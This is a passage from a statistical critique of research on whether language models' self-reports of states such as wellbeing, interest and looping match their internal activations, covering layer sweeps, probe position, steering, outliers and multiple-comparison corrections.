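The model's impulsivity rating did not change reliably when scored by the most probable digit, but it fell when scored by the weighted average, with p below one in a million. Both results can be correct, because the average can change while the most probable digit stays the same. If a model moves from 90% probability on 3 and 10% on 4 to 90% on 3 and 10% on 2, the most probable digit stays at 3 while the average falls from 3.1 to 2.9. The decline was tiny, about 0.11 points over the whole conversation, and impulsivity ratings rose on average in the later version of the study, which had eight models.

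The weighted average uses more information, but it is further from what people usually mean by a self-report. A model that puts half its probability on 0 and half on 9 gets a rating of 4.5, although it would never print a 4 or a 5. The average is also calculated from probabilities that the model computes from its final activations, so correlating it with a probe compares two measurements of the model's internals. A strong correlation between them might not hold for the digits that a user would see.

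## Choosing the layer and the token position

To correlate a word count or rating from a self-report with a model's activations, researchers have to choose which layers to record and at which tokens. No theory predicts which layer should represent a model's happiness or the looping of its processing, so researchers often try every layer and keep the one that gives the best result, a procedure called a sweep. Whether a sweep distorts the finding depends on how the researchers define "best" and which data they use to judge it.

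### Why the best layer looks better than it is

Suppose a researcher has 50 runs, correlates loop words with an activation summary at every layer, and reports only the highest correlation. Each correlation differs from the true one by an error that depends on which 50 texts the model happened to generate. The highest correlation probably has an upward error, so on average it will be too high. The table shows the results to expect if no layer is truly correlated with the words.

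| Independent layers tried | Chance that the best one has p < 0.05 | Typical (median) size of the best correlation, ignoring its sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.22 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.26 |
| 80 | 98% | 0.37 |

Even if neighbouring layers are so similar that testing a model's 80 layers amounts to only ten independent tests, the sweep will produce a significant correlation by chance 40% of the time.

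Picking the best layer from a sweep also exaggerates real correlations. If ten layers all have a true correlation of 0.2 and their errors are independent, the best of them will typically show about 0.4 in 50 runs. The same layer would show about 0.2 in 50 new runs.

Choosing the layer with the highest correlation is circular when the researcher uses the same data to measure that correlation. The simplest remedy is to choose the layer with one set of runs and test it with another, since errors in the second set didn't affect the choice. The researcher can also choose the layer by some other measure, such as how well a probe there separates happy texts from sad ones, and then correlate the probe with ratings from separate conversations. Comparing the best correlation with the best one in shuffled data corrects the p-value, but the correlation itself remains inflated.

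### The precedent in brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) estimates activity in many thousands of small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels, so neuroscientists could search far more places than a model has layers. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, examined studies that correlated brain activity with measures of personality and often reported values above 0.8. They argued that neither measure is reliable enough for that. If reliability is the correlation between a measure and a repeat of itself, then the highest correlation to expect between two measures is

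√(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

If two measures have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, even a perfect underlying relation would give a correlation of only about 0.75. Vul and colleagues attributed higher reported correlations to selection, because researchers calculated a correlation for every voxel and reported only those above some threshold.

The argument about selection applies to language models, but the argument from reliability applies less well. A model that processes the same text twice computes practically the same activations, so a correlation of 0.95 is not suspicious on grounds of reliability alone.

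Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, replied that the critique was overstated because the field already knew to account for multiple tests. Correcting for multiple tests can establish that some voxel is related to a trait, but it leaves the selected correlations too large, and Vul and colleagues had been puzzled by their size. *Discussion of “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”* (2009), another reply, described the problem as a form of selection bias that is neither new nor unique to fMRI.

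Many fMRI studies made the mistake of using the same data for selection and testing, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Chris Baker and colleagues called "double dipping". According to Begley's *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer*, they checked a year's fMRI papers in five leading journals and found the mistake at least once in 57 of the 134 papers (42%).

Double dipping can distort a test even if the researcher selects on a different effect from the one tested. MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, describes a simulation by Kriegeskorte with four conditions, A to D. The simulation selects the region that is more active in A than in D, then uses the same data to test whether that region is more active in A than in B. The true difference between A and B is zero, yet the test gives p < 0.01. Some voxels enter the region because noise raised their activity in A, and the same noise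 makes A look higher than B. Selecting the region with independent data removes the false result.

### How Dadfar chose layer 5

Dadfar steered Llama 3.1 70B at each of its 80 layers in turn and measured how much the density of introspective words rose. The rise at layer 5 was about eight times that at the next-best layer, so Dadfar used activations from layer 5 for the correlations. In the 8B model, the rise was largest at layer 2 of 32, which is the same relative depth, but it was only about 1.5 times that at the next-best layer.

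The choice of layer 5 does not make Dadfar's "loop" correlation circular, although the choice and the correlation both involve introspective words, much as both comparisons in Kriegeskorte's simulation involve condition A. Dadfar chose the layer from steered runs and calculated the correlation from 50 unsteered ones, so chance errors in the layer sweep could not carry over into the correlation.

It is less clear that layer 5 has a special role in introspection. Activation norms usually grow from layer to layer, so a steering strength of 2.5 is large relative to the norms at layer 5 but would be small at a layer with norms of 50. If Dadfar used the same strength throughout the sweep, early layers had an advantage unrelated to self-examination. Recording activations at a few other layers would help. If "loop" correlated just as well with autocorrelation at layer 40, layer 5 would not be special,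 and if the correlation vanished at layers 4 and 6, chance would be a more likely explanation.

For Qwen, Dadfar reports finding layer 8 of 64 with the same sweep, by measuring the change in introspective words at each layer. But Dadfar did not steer Qwen, so it is unclear what could have changed the words. If Dadfar chose the layer using the correlations themselves, they are inflated. A sweep of 64 layers would be another way for the weak rank correlations for "expand" and "resonance" to arise by chance, though not the much stronger one for "mirror".

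### Before or after the question

A model computes its activations at each token only from the text up to that token. If a user chats with a model and then asks it to rate how happy it is with a number, the activations from before the question cannot reflect the question, while later ones can reflect the word "happy", the request for a number and the answer that the model is about to give.

The token position affects what a correlation can show. If the model's rating correlates with activations from before the question, that would suggest the rating carries information about the state the model was already in, which is what someone monitoring a conversation would want to know. The model computes the rating from the activations just before the answer, so a correlation there might only connect two stages of the same calculation.

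Dadfar's design cannot separate these cases. The activation summaries cover whole runs, including the tokens at which the model writes "loop".

### The first version of the rating study

Martorell (2026) published the first version of the rating study, *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played the user in the 40 conversations, which covered everyday topics such as repairing a tap or recovering from burnout. After each of the ten turns in a conversation, Martorell asked the model under study to rate each of the four states separately, without showing it its earlier ratings, which gave 400 ratings of each state.

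To choose a layer for each probe, Martorell used 40 short texts, 20 for each end of the scale, such as happy and sad statements. At each layer in the middle 60% of the model, Martorell measured how many standard deviations separated the probe scores of the two groups, and kept the layer with the widest gap. In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, this was layer 16 for wellbeing, 14 for interest, 10 for focus and 13 for impulsivity. The final probe score was an average over that layer and the two layers on each side, and over all the tokens of the response just before the question.

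This choice was not circular, because the 40 texts involved no ratings. The gaps of 1.7 to 3.6 standard deviations are somewhat inflated, since each is the largest of 19, but they are too wide for selection alone to explain. A layer that separates happy texts from sad ones may still be the wrong place to find what the model uses when it rates itself. If so, the correlation with the ratings is probably too low.

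The correlations were high for wellbeing and interest. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation. Isotonic R² is the share of the variance in the ratings explained by the best-fitting curve that never falls as the probe score rises.

| State | Spearman, 3B model | Isotonic R², 3B model | Isotonic R² with a random direction, 3B model | Isotonic R², 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
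| Interest | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Focus | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Impulsivity | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

In the 8B model, the probes for two states predicted the ratings almost perfectly, and the probes for the other two hardly predicted them. Martorell concluded that introspection can improve with model size, citing an average R² of 0.12 in a 1B model, 0.37 in the 3B model and 0.61 in the 8B model. These averages leave out focus in the 1B model and impulsivity in the 8B model because steering along those probes moved the ratings in the wrong direction. With impulsivity included, the 8B model's average falls to 0.46.

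Excluding probes this way is closer to circular than choosing the layer was, because it depends on the ratings. A probe is less likely to correlate with the rating if steering along it does not move the rating as expected, so dropping such probes tends to raise the average correlation. Martorell reported the excluded results, so readers can add them back.

A second analysis of the unsteered 3B model, done to match the tests of the other model sizes, gave different values. The Spearman correlation for focus was 0.27 instead of 0.40, and the R² for interest was 0.66 instead of 0.54.

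### The second version

In the later version, *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi compared the ratings with probe scores from before and after the question. The scores from before the question explained 2.0% of the variance in the ratings (a correlation of about 0.14), and the scores from after it explained 13.6% (about 0.37).

Both percentages are averages over only the combinations of model and state in which the relation was positive and significant. After the question, 19 of the 32 combinations (eight models with four states each) met that condition. Averaging only the successes inflates the result, just as reporting only the best layers does. Across all 32 combinations, the probe explained 1.0% of the variance before the question and 8.4% after it.

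Asking the question also shifted the probe score by 3.1 standard deviations, so a probe applied after the question measures a state that the question has greatly changed. Later scores can still show which of two cases is higher, but they are poor evidence of what either score was before the question.

The two versions differ in at least six ways.

| Choice | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
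| Models | Mainly Llama 3.2 3B, with parts repeated in four others | Eight |
| Conversations per model | 40 | 100 |
| Layers in each probe score | Five, averaged | One, chosen on held-out texts |
| Position of the probe | Before the question | Before and after the question |
| Turn number | Not adjusted for in the main correlations | Adjusted for |
| Variance explained | Isotonic R² | Based on a mixed model |

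### What could explain the drop

The percentages from the two versions are not directly comparable. Isotonic regression can fit a curve of any non-falling shape, so it fits some of the noise, and its R² is above zero even when the two variables are unrelated. In the first version, isotonic R² reached 11% for a random direction, more than five times the 2.0% that the second version reported for real probes. Isotonic R² can also differ greatly from a rank correlation in the same data. For wellbeing in Qwen 2.5 7B, the first version reported an R² of 0.76 but a Spearman correlation of only 0.49, which squares to 0.24.

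A mixed model is a regression that accounts for repeated measurements of the same conversation, usually by giving each conversation its own baseline. This can remove much of the difference between conversations. If a chat about burnout lowers both the rating and the probe score throughout, this contributes to the agreement measured by isotonic R², but a mixed model may attribute most of it to the baselines.

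The adjustment for turn removes a different source of agreement. In the first version, both the rating and the probe score for interest rose as conversations went on. Pooling all ten turns makes them correlate even if they rose for unrelated reasons. But Martorell had also calculated the correlations separately at each turn, which excludes this effect. At the first turn they were 0.52 for wellbeing, 0.55 for interest, 0.26 for focus and 0.65 for impulsivity, all significant except the one for focus. The adjustment for turn therefore cannot account for the whole drop.

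The position of the probe can't explain the difference between the versions' results either, because according to the published methods, the first version also read it before the question. Averaging five neighbouring layers instead of using one would probably make only a modest difference, though this is a guess.

The result for interest in the 8B model is especially puzzling. The first version found a nearly perfect correlation before the question. The second version also found a strong relation, but after the question, where a rise of one standard deviation in the probe score went with a change of at least 0.84 standard deviations in the rating. Before the question, the average association across states in the second version did not grow reliably with model size in either the Llama or the Gemma family.

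The appendix to the second version repeats the analysis without adjusting for turn, but this does not isolate the effects of the new conversations, layers and statistics. To find the cause of the drop, researchers could start from the first version's 40 conversations and introduce the later choices one at a time. Until they do, the drop should not be attributed to any particular choice. The second version is still the better guide because it covers more models and conversations and adjusts for turn.

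### Whether a rating matches its own probe

If a happiness rating reflects happiness, it should be more strongly associated with the happiness probe than with the probes for interest, focus or impulsivity. Martorell and Bianchi tested this with the probes read after the question, where the relation between probes and ratings was stronger. The matching probe had the strongest association with the rating in only 9 of 32 cases, when 8 would be expected by chance, and the weakest in ten. In Llama 3.2 3B, a one-standard-deviation rise in the wellbeing probe went with a rise of 0.67 standard deviations in the focus rating, compared with 0.03 for the same rise in the focus probe.

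In a more sensitive test, Martorell and Bianchi subtracted each rating's association with the strongest other probe from its association with the matching probe. The average difference was −0.08, compared with −0.15 when they shuffled the probes among the states (p = 0.013). So the ratings are slightly more specific to their matching probes than chance would predict, though another probe usually has a stronger association.

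Overlap between the probes explained little of the variation in these cross-associations. The similarity between two probes accounted for 3% of it when measured by the angle between their directions, and 11% when measured by the correlation between their scores. The ratings also resembled each other more than the probes did. Ratings of wellbeing and focus had a correlation of 0.42, compared with −0.05 for the matching probes before the question and 0.16 after it.

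One possible explanation is that the model answers all the questions partly from a general impression of how the conversation is going. The self-ratings of focus support this, as they were more closely associated with ratings of the user's focus (0.38) than with ratings of the assistant's (0.31). For the other three states, the association with ratings of the assistant was stronger.

### What steering adds

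The best evidence that the ratings depend on the probed states comes from steering. In the first version, steering Llama 3.2 3B towards happiness raised its happiness rating, and the same held for the other three states. The conversation's text stayed the same, so Martorell argued that the text alone could not explain the change.

In the second version, Martorell and Bianchi repeated the experiment but steered at only some of the tokens. The table shows how many points the rating rose when they switched from steering against the state to steering towards it. They steered twice as strongly for impulsivity as for the other states.

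| State | Steering at all tokens | Only before the question | Only the last response before the question | Only from the question onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.46 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 1.36 |

Almost all of the effect arises while the model reads the question and prepares its answer. The model can still draw on activations from earlier in the conversation when it answers, but steering those activations made almost no difference to its ratings of wellbeing, interest or impulsivity. Focus was a partial exception, as its rating rose by 0.81 points. These results fit the weak correlations before the question and are stronger evidence, because changing the activations directly does not depend on how much they vary between conversations.

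Steering from the question onwards could change a model's self-report without the model monitoring anything. For example, a direction that makes the model write more cheerfully might also make it choose a higher number when the question is about happiness. Asking the steered model to rate the user's happiness would help test for this. If that rating rose just as much, the steering would be changing the model's answers in general rather than its self-report specifically.

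The first version also tested whether steering along one state's direction could make the ratings of another state more accurate. Steering towards focus raised the R² for wellbeing by up to 0.30, and Martorell put this figure in the abstract. This was the largest improvement among the combinations of states tested, so it is probably an overestimate, although the trend remained significant after correction for 12 tests.

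According to Martorell and Bianchi, Anthropic read its probes after the question in the tests reported in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Agreement between these probes and the models' answers could reflect a state that the question produced. To show that the answers describe a state the models were already in, Anthropic would also need to read the probes before asking.

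## Summarising activations and setting cut-offs

After choosing a layer, a researcher has to choose how to summarise its activations. Dadfar took the norm of the activation at each token, which turned a run of 10,000 tokens into a series of 10,000 norms, and calculated most of the summaries from that series. In the table, T is the number of tokens in the run, nₜ is the norm at token t, and n̄ is the average norm.

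| Summary | Formula | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | Σ(nₜ − n̄)(nₜ₋₁ − n̄) / Σ(nₜ − n̄)² | Slow drift in the norms |
| Maximum norm | The largest nₜ | The number of tokens, or one unusual token |
| Norm standard deviation | √[Σ(nₜ − n̄)² / T] | The overall size of the norms |
| Sparsity | Share of the numbers in each activation that lie between −0.1 and 0.1 | The overall size of the norms |
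| Low-frequency power | [Σnₜ cos(2πkt/T)]² + [Σnₜ sin(2πkt/T)]², added up over small values of k | The number of tokens |

The last formula comes from a Fourier transform, which breaks the series of norms into waves. Wave k completes k cycles over the run, so waves with small k rise and fall slowly. Dadfar does not state the largest k that counts as low-frequency.

### Autocorrelation does not measure looping

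Dadfar interprets high autocorrelation to mean that "activation vectors at successive tokens are more self-similar". But the calculation uses only norms, which contain no information about direction. The vectors (5, 0) and (0, 5) both have a norm of 5, although they are at right angles. If the norm rises slowly through a run, the autocorrelation will be close to 1 even if successive activations point in unrelated directions.

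Lag-1 autocorrelation can also miss a loop. If the norms alternate between 1 and 2, the series repeats perfectly, but the lag-1 autocorrelation is about −1 because every high value follows a low one. The repetition appears only at a lag of 2. If a model keeps repeating a line of 20 tokens, the norms will match at a lag of 20, but the lag-1 autocorrelation could be high or low.

Slow changes in a run can produce autocorrelation without any repetition. Suppose the norms vary randomly from token to token, and their average rises by two standard deviations of this random variation halfway through the run. The shift alone gives an autocorrelation of 0.5. Dadfar's runs may well shift like this, because the observations start wordy and become sparse.

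Whether such a shift affects Dadfar's figures depends on how Dadfar calculated the correlation, which is described as "averaged over the sequence". If Dadfar calculated it within short windows and averaged the results, one shift would hardly matter, but if Dadfar calculated it once over the whole run, the shift would have its full effect.

Other measures would fit Dadfar's interpretation better. One is the average cosine similarity between successive activations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The LessWrong forum post *the residual stream has a geometry of time* uses another, the autocorrelation at many lags of the activations' position along a chosen direction. If "loop" words also correlated with measures like these, Dadfar's interpretation would be much more convincing.

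### Maximum, spread and sparsity

The maximum norm tends to be higher in longer runs because more tokens give more chances for a high value. Dadfar reports runs of roughly 3,000 to 30,000 tokens. If the norms were independent draws from a normal distribution, the maximum would be about 3.5 standard deviations above the average in the shortest runs and about 4.1 in the longest. The effect was probably modest in Llama, where no control word correlated above 0.30 with the maximum norm.

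The maximum norm also depends on the topic. In Llama's descriptive texts, it averaged 3.04 for electrical surges and 2.59 for crowds. The correlation of 0.60 between "surge" words and the maximum norm in these texts might therefore come largely from differences between the five topics. Calculating the correlation within each topic would remove these differences, although each topic has only five texts. Using the 99th percentile of the norms instead of the maximum would make the measure depend less on text length and on single tokens.

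The standard deviation of the norms doubles if every norm doubles, so a run with larger activations looks more variable even if the relative variation is the same. Dividing by the average norm would correct for this. Both measures are defensible, but they could rank the runs differently.

The problem with sparsity is more serious because, with a fixed cut-off of 0.1, it may mainly reflect the norm. Dadfar instead takes high sparsity to mean that a few dimensions do most of the processing. The squared norm is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in the activation, so if the norm is n, at most n²/0.01 of them can be 0.1 or larger in size. For a norm of 3, which is typical of the maximum in Llama's descriptive texts about surges, at most 900 of the 8,192 numbers can be that large. Sparsity is then at least 89%, however the model distributes its processing, and about 99.7% if the numbers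 follow a normal distribution.

Dadfar does not report the size of Qwen's norms, so the same cut-off could mean something quite different in that model. Setting the cut-off as a fraction of each token's norm would make the models easier to compare. No main result depends on sparsity, though Dadfar mentions a suggestive correlation between sparsity and "void" words in pooled data and attributes it to a few extreme steered runs.

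Testing another sparsity cut-off would require new runs, because Dadfar's public data archive is too small to hold the activations. The archive is 3.7 MB, whereas a single Llama run of 3,000 tokens produces about 25 million activation values at layer 5. Dadfar has published the scripts, so other researchers could do these runs and save the activations.

### Normalising the summaries

The table shows the correlations with spectral power before and after Dadfar divided it by the number of tokens.

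| Model and words | Frequency of the waves | r, total power | r, power per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mirror | Low | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Qwen, expand | Low | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Qwen, resonance | Middle | 0.45 | −0.04 |
| Llama, pulse | Low | 0.29 | About 0.28 (calculated from p = 0.052) |

The "resonance" correlation had a p-value of 0.001 before normalisation and disappeared after it. A researcher who had not checked for the effect of length could easily have published the correlation, but Dadfar reports a null result.

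Dividing by the number of tokens, T, does not always remove the effect of length. In the formula above, the total power over all frequencies equals T² times the average squared norm, so it still grows with T after one division. Some software already divides by T, so one more division is enough. Researchers also have to subtract the average norm first, because otherwise the k = 0 term, which is the squared sum of all the norms, can be far larger than the rest. Dadfar does not describe either step.

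The normalisation seems to have worked anyway, because the control words' correlations in Qwen were all below 0.13 after it. Length can therefore probably explain very little of the remaining correlation of 0.60 for "mirror". That makes the result for "mirror" more convincing than the one for "loop" on this point, although repetition or the list format could still be responsible.

Martorell and Bianchi used a different kind of normalisation to build their probes. Some numbers in an activation vary far more than the rest, and in Gemma 3 a single one accounts for a large share of the total variance. That number can then account for most of the difference between the average happy and sad activations, even if it has little to do with happiness. They therefore divided the difference in each number by that number's variance among responses of the same kind.

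To see why this helps, suppose an activation has only two numbers, which vary independently. The first differs by 1 on average between happy and sad texts and has a variance of 0.25 within each group. The second differs by 5 but has a variance of 100. The plain difference gives the direction (1, 5), along which the groups are 1 × 1 + 5 × 5 = 26 units apart. The standard deviation along it is √(1² × 0.25 + 5² × 100), or about 50, so the groups are only 0.52 standard deviations apart. Dividing each difference by its variance gives the direction (4, 0.05), along which the groups are 2.06 standard deviations apart.

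Without this step, the separation between the two groups disappeared or reversed across whole ranges of layers in the Gemma models. Qwen's interest probe also needed the step. Using the plain difference would be hard to defend in those cases, but either method would be reasonable for most of the other probes.

Researchers also choose the unit of measurement. Martorell and Bianchi found that a rating question shifts the probe score by 3.1 standard deviations, using the standard deviation of scores at the start of the next ordinary response. The standard deviation of scores after the rating question is typically only a fifth as large, so using it instead would make the same shift about 15 standard deviations. They chose the unit that the question had not affected, which also gave the smaller figure.

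### Removing outliers

A single run can create a significant correlation. Suppose 49 runs show no relation between a word count and an activation summary, and one more run is five standard deviations above the average of those 49 on both. The correlation across all 50 is then 0.33, with a p-value of about 0.02.

Removing outliers lowered Dadfar's correlation for "loop" from 0.44 to 0.38 and for "surge" from 0.44 to 0.32. It raised the correlation for "shimmer" from 0.33 to 0.42 in the steered runs and from 0.36 to 0.43 for the change within pairs. Researchers who could decide afterwards whether to remove outliers could therefore choose the higher figure each time. Dadfar led with the correlations from all runs, even where removing outliers made them stronger, and reported the other versions alongside.

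Dadfar does not say what counted as an outlier. Removing outliers lowered the correlation between Qwen's "resonance" and maximum norm from 0.54 to 0.30 (p = 0.035). In an ordinary test, a correlation of 0.30 with that p-value requires at least 48 runs, so Dadfar probably removed only one or two. The removed runs might be valid ones in which the model used "resonance" often and its activations were unusually large, but a correlation that falls by almost half without one or two runs needs to be tested on new data.

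### Excluding runs and summaries

Dadfar's steering comparison excluded nine runs in which the model had repeated itself for more than 10,000 characters, all under the neutral prompt. Steering raised the density of introspective words by 0.62 standard deviations without these runs and 0.65 with them, so the exclusion slightly weakened the reported effect. Dadfar gives a p-value below 0.00001 for the 0.65 figure, but an ordinary t-test with 50 runs per condition would give about 0.002.

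Dadfar may not have applied the rule consistently. Dadfar writes in the discussion that repetitive runs were more common with steering under the pattern-matching prompt, but reports no exclusions there, and the p-value of 0.0007 matches 50 runs per condition. The repetition in those runs may have been too short to meet the cut-off. Dadfar also kept all 50 runs in the "loop" analysis, although repeated lines can inflate that word count too. Applying the exclusion rule to those runs would be a simple check.

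For Qwen, Dadfar dropped one activation summary, the sign change rate. Dadfar defines it as the fraction of dimensions in the first principal component that change sign from one token to the next. This definition is unclear because the first principal component is the single direction along which the activations vary most, so each token has only one position on it and one sign.

Dadfar required a run to have more tokens than there are numbers in each activation. 14 of the 50 Qwen runs were too short, and Dadfar dropped the sign change rate. Calculating it for the other 36 runs would have been equally defensible. In Llama, the same rule would require more than 8,192 tokens, but Dadfar does not report how many Llama runs were long enough. No published correlation uses the sign change rate, so dropping it did not remove or create a finding.

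### Significance as a cut-off

Dadfar also used a cut-off to decide which correlations are specific to introspection. A pairing of words with an activation summary qualified if its correlation was significant in the introspective runs but not in the descriptive texts. Dadfar calls "the joint pattern of significance in one and null in the other" the unit of evidence.

This rule compares whether each correlation is significant instead of comparing the correlations themselves. Gelman and Stern described the error in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006). *Banishing “Black/White Thinking”* applies their numbers to two imaginary drugs that help mice stay on a rotating rod. Drug A adds 25 seconds, with a standard error of 10 (p = 0.012), while drug B adds 10 seconds with the same standard error (p = 0.32). Only drug A's effect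 is statistically significant, but the difference between the drugs is 15 seconds with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14. The p-value for that difference is about 0.29, so there is little evidence that drug A is better.

The problem also arises when p-values are far apart, not only when they fall just either side of the threshold, like those for "pulse" before and after normalisation. Gelman's blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p = 0.005 with p = 0.2, which correspond to estimates 2.81 and 1.28 standard errors from zero. If the estimates come from two identical experiments, they differ by 1.53 standard errors, but the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of each estimate. The p-value for the difference is therefore about 0.28.

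The error is common. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found that researchers properly tested whether a treatment affected the sexes differently only 29% of the time. It also cites an analysis of 520 neuroscience articles, which found the error in about half of the articles where it could have occurred. A well-known oxytocin study closely resembles Dadfar's case. According to *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience*, the oxytocin researchers found a significant effect in a game involving trust but not in one involving only risk, and concluded that oxytocin "specifically affects trust" without testing whether the two effects differed.

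### Testing the difference between two correlations

Fisher's test compares two correlations from separate sets of texts. As *Testing the Magnitude of Correlations Across Experimental Conditions* explains, it first transforms each correlation:

F(r) = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

The uncertainty of the transformed value depends almost entirely on the number of texts, N. The test statistic is

z = [F(r₁) − F(r₂)] / √[1/(N₁ − 3) + 1/(N₂ − 3)]

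For "loop", F(0.44) is 0.472 and F(0.05) is 0.050. With 50 introspective runs and 25 descriptive texts, the denominator is √(1/47 + 1/22), or 0.258, so z is 1.63 and p is 0.10. Dadfar does not report this test, so the z and p values in the table are calculated from the published correlations.

| Words and activation summary | r, introspective runs | r, descriptive texts | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
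| Llama, loop and autocorrelation | 0.44 | 0.05 | 1.63 | 0.10 |
| Llama, surge and maximum norm | 0.44 | 0.60 | −0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen, resonance and maximum norm | 0.54 | 0.16 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| Qwen, mirror and low-frequency power | 0.62 | −0.09 | 3.16 | 0.002 |
| Qwen, expand and low-frequency power | 0.58 | −0.14 | 3.11 | 0.002 |

"Mirror" and "expand" pass, but "loop" and "resonance" do not. There is therefore only weak evidence that the "loop" correlation, Dadfar's main example, is specific to introspection. The evidence is weaker still with rank correlations, which were 0.36 in the introspective runs and 0.10 in the descriptive texts, giving a p-value of about 0.3.

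"Mirror" is the most robust of the four. Using the introspective correlation of 0.54 that Dadfar found after removing outliers, z is still 2.7. For "expand", using the introspective correlation without outliers reduces z to 2.1 and raises p to about 0.04. These figures are rough because Dadfar doesn't report values without outliers for the descriptive texts.

All the p-values are approximate. Fisher's test assumes that both variables are roughly normal, but counts of rare words often are not. It also assumes that the texts are independent, but the descriptive texts come in groups of five on the same topic. A significant difference would not show that introspection caused it, because the two kinds of text also differ in format.

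As Dadfar argues, the "loop" correlation of 0.05 in the descriptive texts is well below any effect that 25 texts could detect, but this does not rule out a larger correlation. The 95% confidence interval extends from −0.35 to 0.44, and a study with 25 texts would miss a true correlation of 0.44 about 40% of the time. If the true value were exactly 0.44, a result as low as 0.05 would have only about a 2% chance of occurring. But 0.44 is an uncertain estimate from 50 runs, and the true value might be considerably lower.

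Suppose the true correlation is 0.3 in both kinds of text, so it isn't specific to introspection. The 50 introspective runs would give a significant result 56% of the time, and the 25 descriptive texts would fail to 69% of the time. Dadfar's rule would therefore label the pair as specific to introspection in about 39% of studies. Only about 13% would show the opposite pattern, because the smaller sample is more likely to miss the correlation.

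Martorell and Bianchi tested whether a rating is related to the probe score after any question or only after its own, by also reading the probe after a question about the length of the previous response. For wellbeing, the association with the rating was 0.33 after its own question and 0.07 after the one about length. They tested this difference directly by repeatedly resampling the conversation topics and recalculating both associations. The difference was significant for wellbeing and for the other three states.

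Their study also illustrates how unstable significance can be when effects are small. They measured the probe before the rating question in two ways, as an average over the model's last response and at the first token of that response. Each method gave a positive and significant association with the rating in 13 of the 32 combinations of model and state, but only nine of the 13 were the same for both. A researcher who used one method would report interest in Gemma 3 1B as a success and interest in Llama 3.2 1B as a failure, and the other method would give the opposite results.

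Researchers can compare published correlations with *cocor*, a free software package that performs Fisher's test. It can also compare two correlations from the same runs, such as the 0.44 for "loop" and the 0.40 for "pull", but this requires the correlation between the two word counts, which Dadfar does not report. Sample size is the main obstacle to comparing introspective and descriptive texts. If the true correlations for "loop" are 0.44 and 0.05, about 91 texts of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

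## What multiple-comparison correction protects against

Dadfar's five groups of words and six activation summaries for Llama make 30 possible correlations. If the words had no relation to the activations and the 30 tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. The real chance is lower because all 30 tests use the same 50 runs and some of the summaries measure similar things, but it is still well above 5%.

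Multiple-comparison correction accounts for the number of tests by requiring a smaller p-value for each one to count as significant. Researchers have to decide which error rate to control and which tests to include. The arithmetic is then easy, but the choice of tests can change whether a result is significant.

### Two error rates

A family is the set of tests that a researcher corrects together. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, so a researcher who controls it at 5% accepts that a long list of findings may contain a few false positives.

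Controlling the familywise rate makes sense when the conclusion will depend on a single correlation, as it does on the one for "loop" in Dadfar's abstract. Controlling the false discovery rate suits a search for promising pairs to retest. The two rates are equal if no real relations exist, because every finding is then false.

### Four ways to set the limits

The Bonferroni method divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With 30 tests, each needs a p-value of at most 0.0017. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the chances for each test, which is 5%, so the method works however the tests are related. But it greatly reduces statistical power. With 50 runs, a correlation has to reach about 0.43 instead of 0.28 to be significant, and the chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 falls from 56% to about 14%.

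Holm's method gives the same protection as the Bonferroni correction and always finds at least as many significant results. For 30 tests, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/30, the second with 0.05/29, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate. Suppose a researcher runs 30 tests and six have p-values of 0.01 or less. Chance would produce at most 30 × 0.01 = 0.3 such results on average, so about 0.3/6, or 5%, of the six are likely to be false. The method finds the longest list of results for which this estimate is at most 5%. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × i/m, where i is its rank, and keeps that result and all those with smaller p-values.

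The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate when the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version controls it however the tests are related, because it divides every p-value limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For 30 tests that sum is about 4, so each limit is about a quarter as large.

The four methods can disagree considerably, as five invented p-values show.

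| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Benjamini-Yekutieli limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.009 |
| 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 | 0.013 |
| 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.018 |
| 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.022 |
| Results kept | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the third result, even though its p-value of 0.032 is above the limit for its rank, because the fourth result passes. A researcher who chose the correction method after seeing these p-values could report one, two or four findings, so that choice is a researcher degree of freedom.

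### The nine tests that Dadfar corrected

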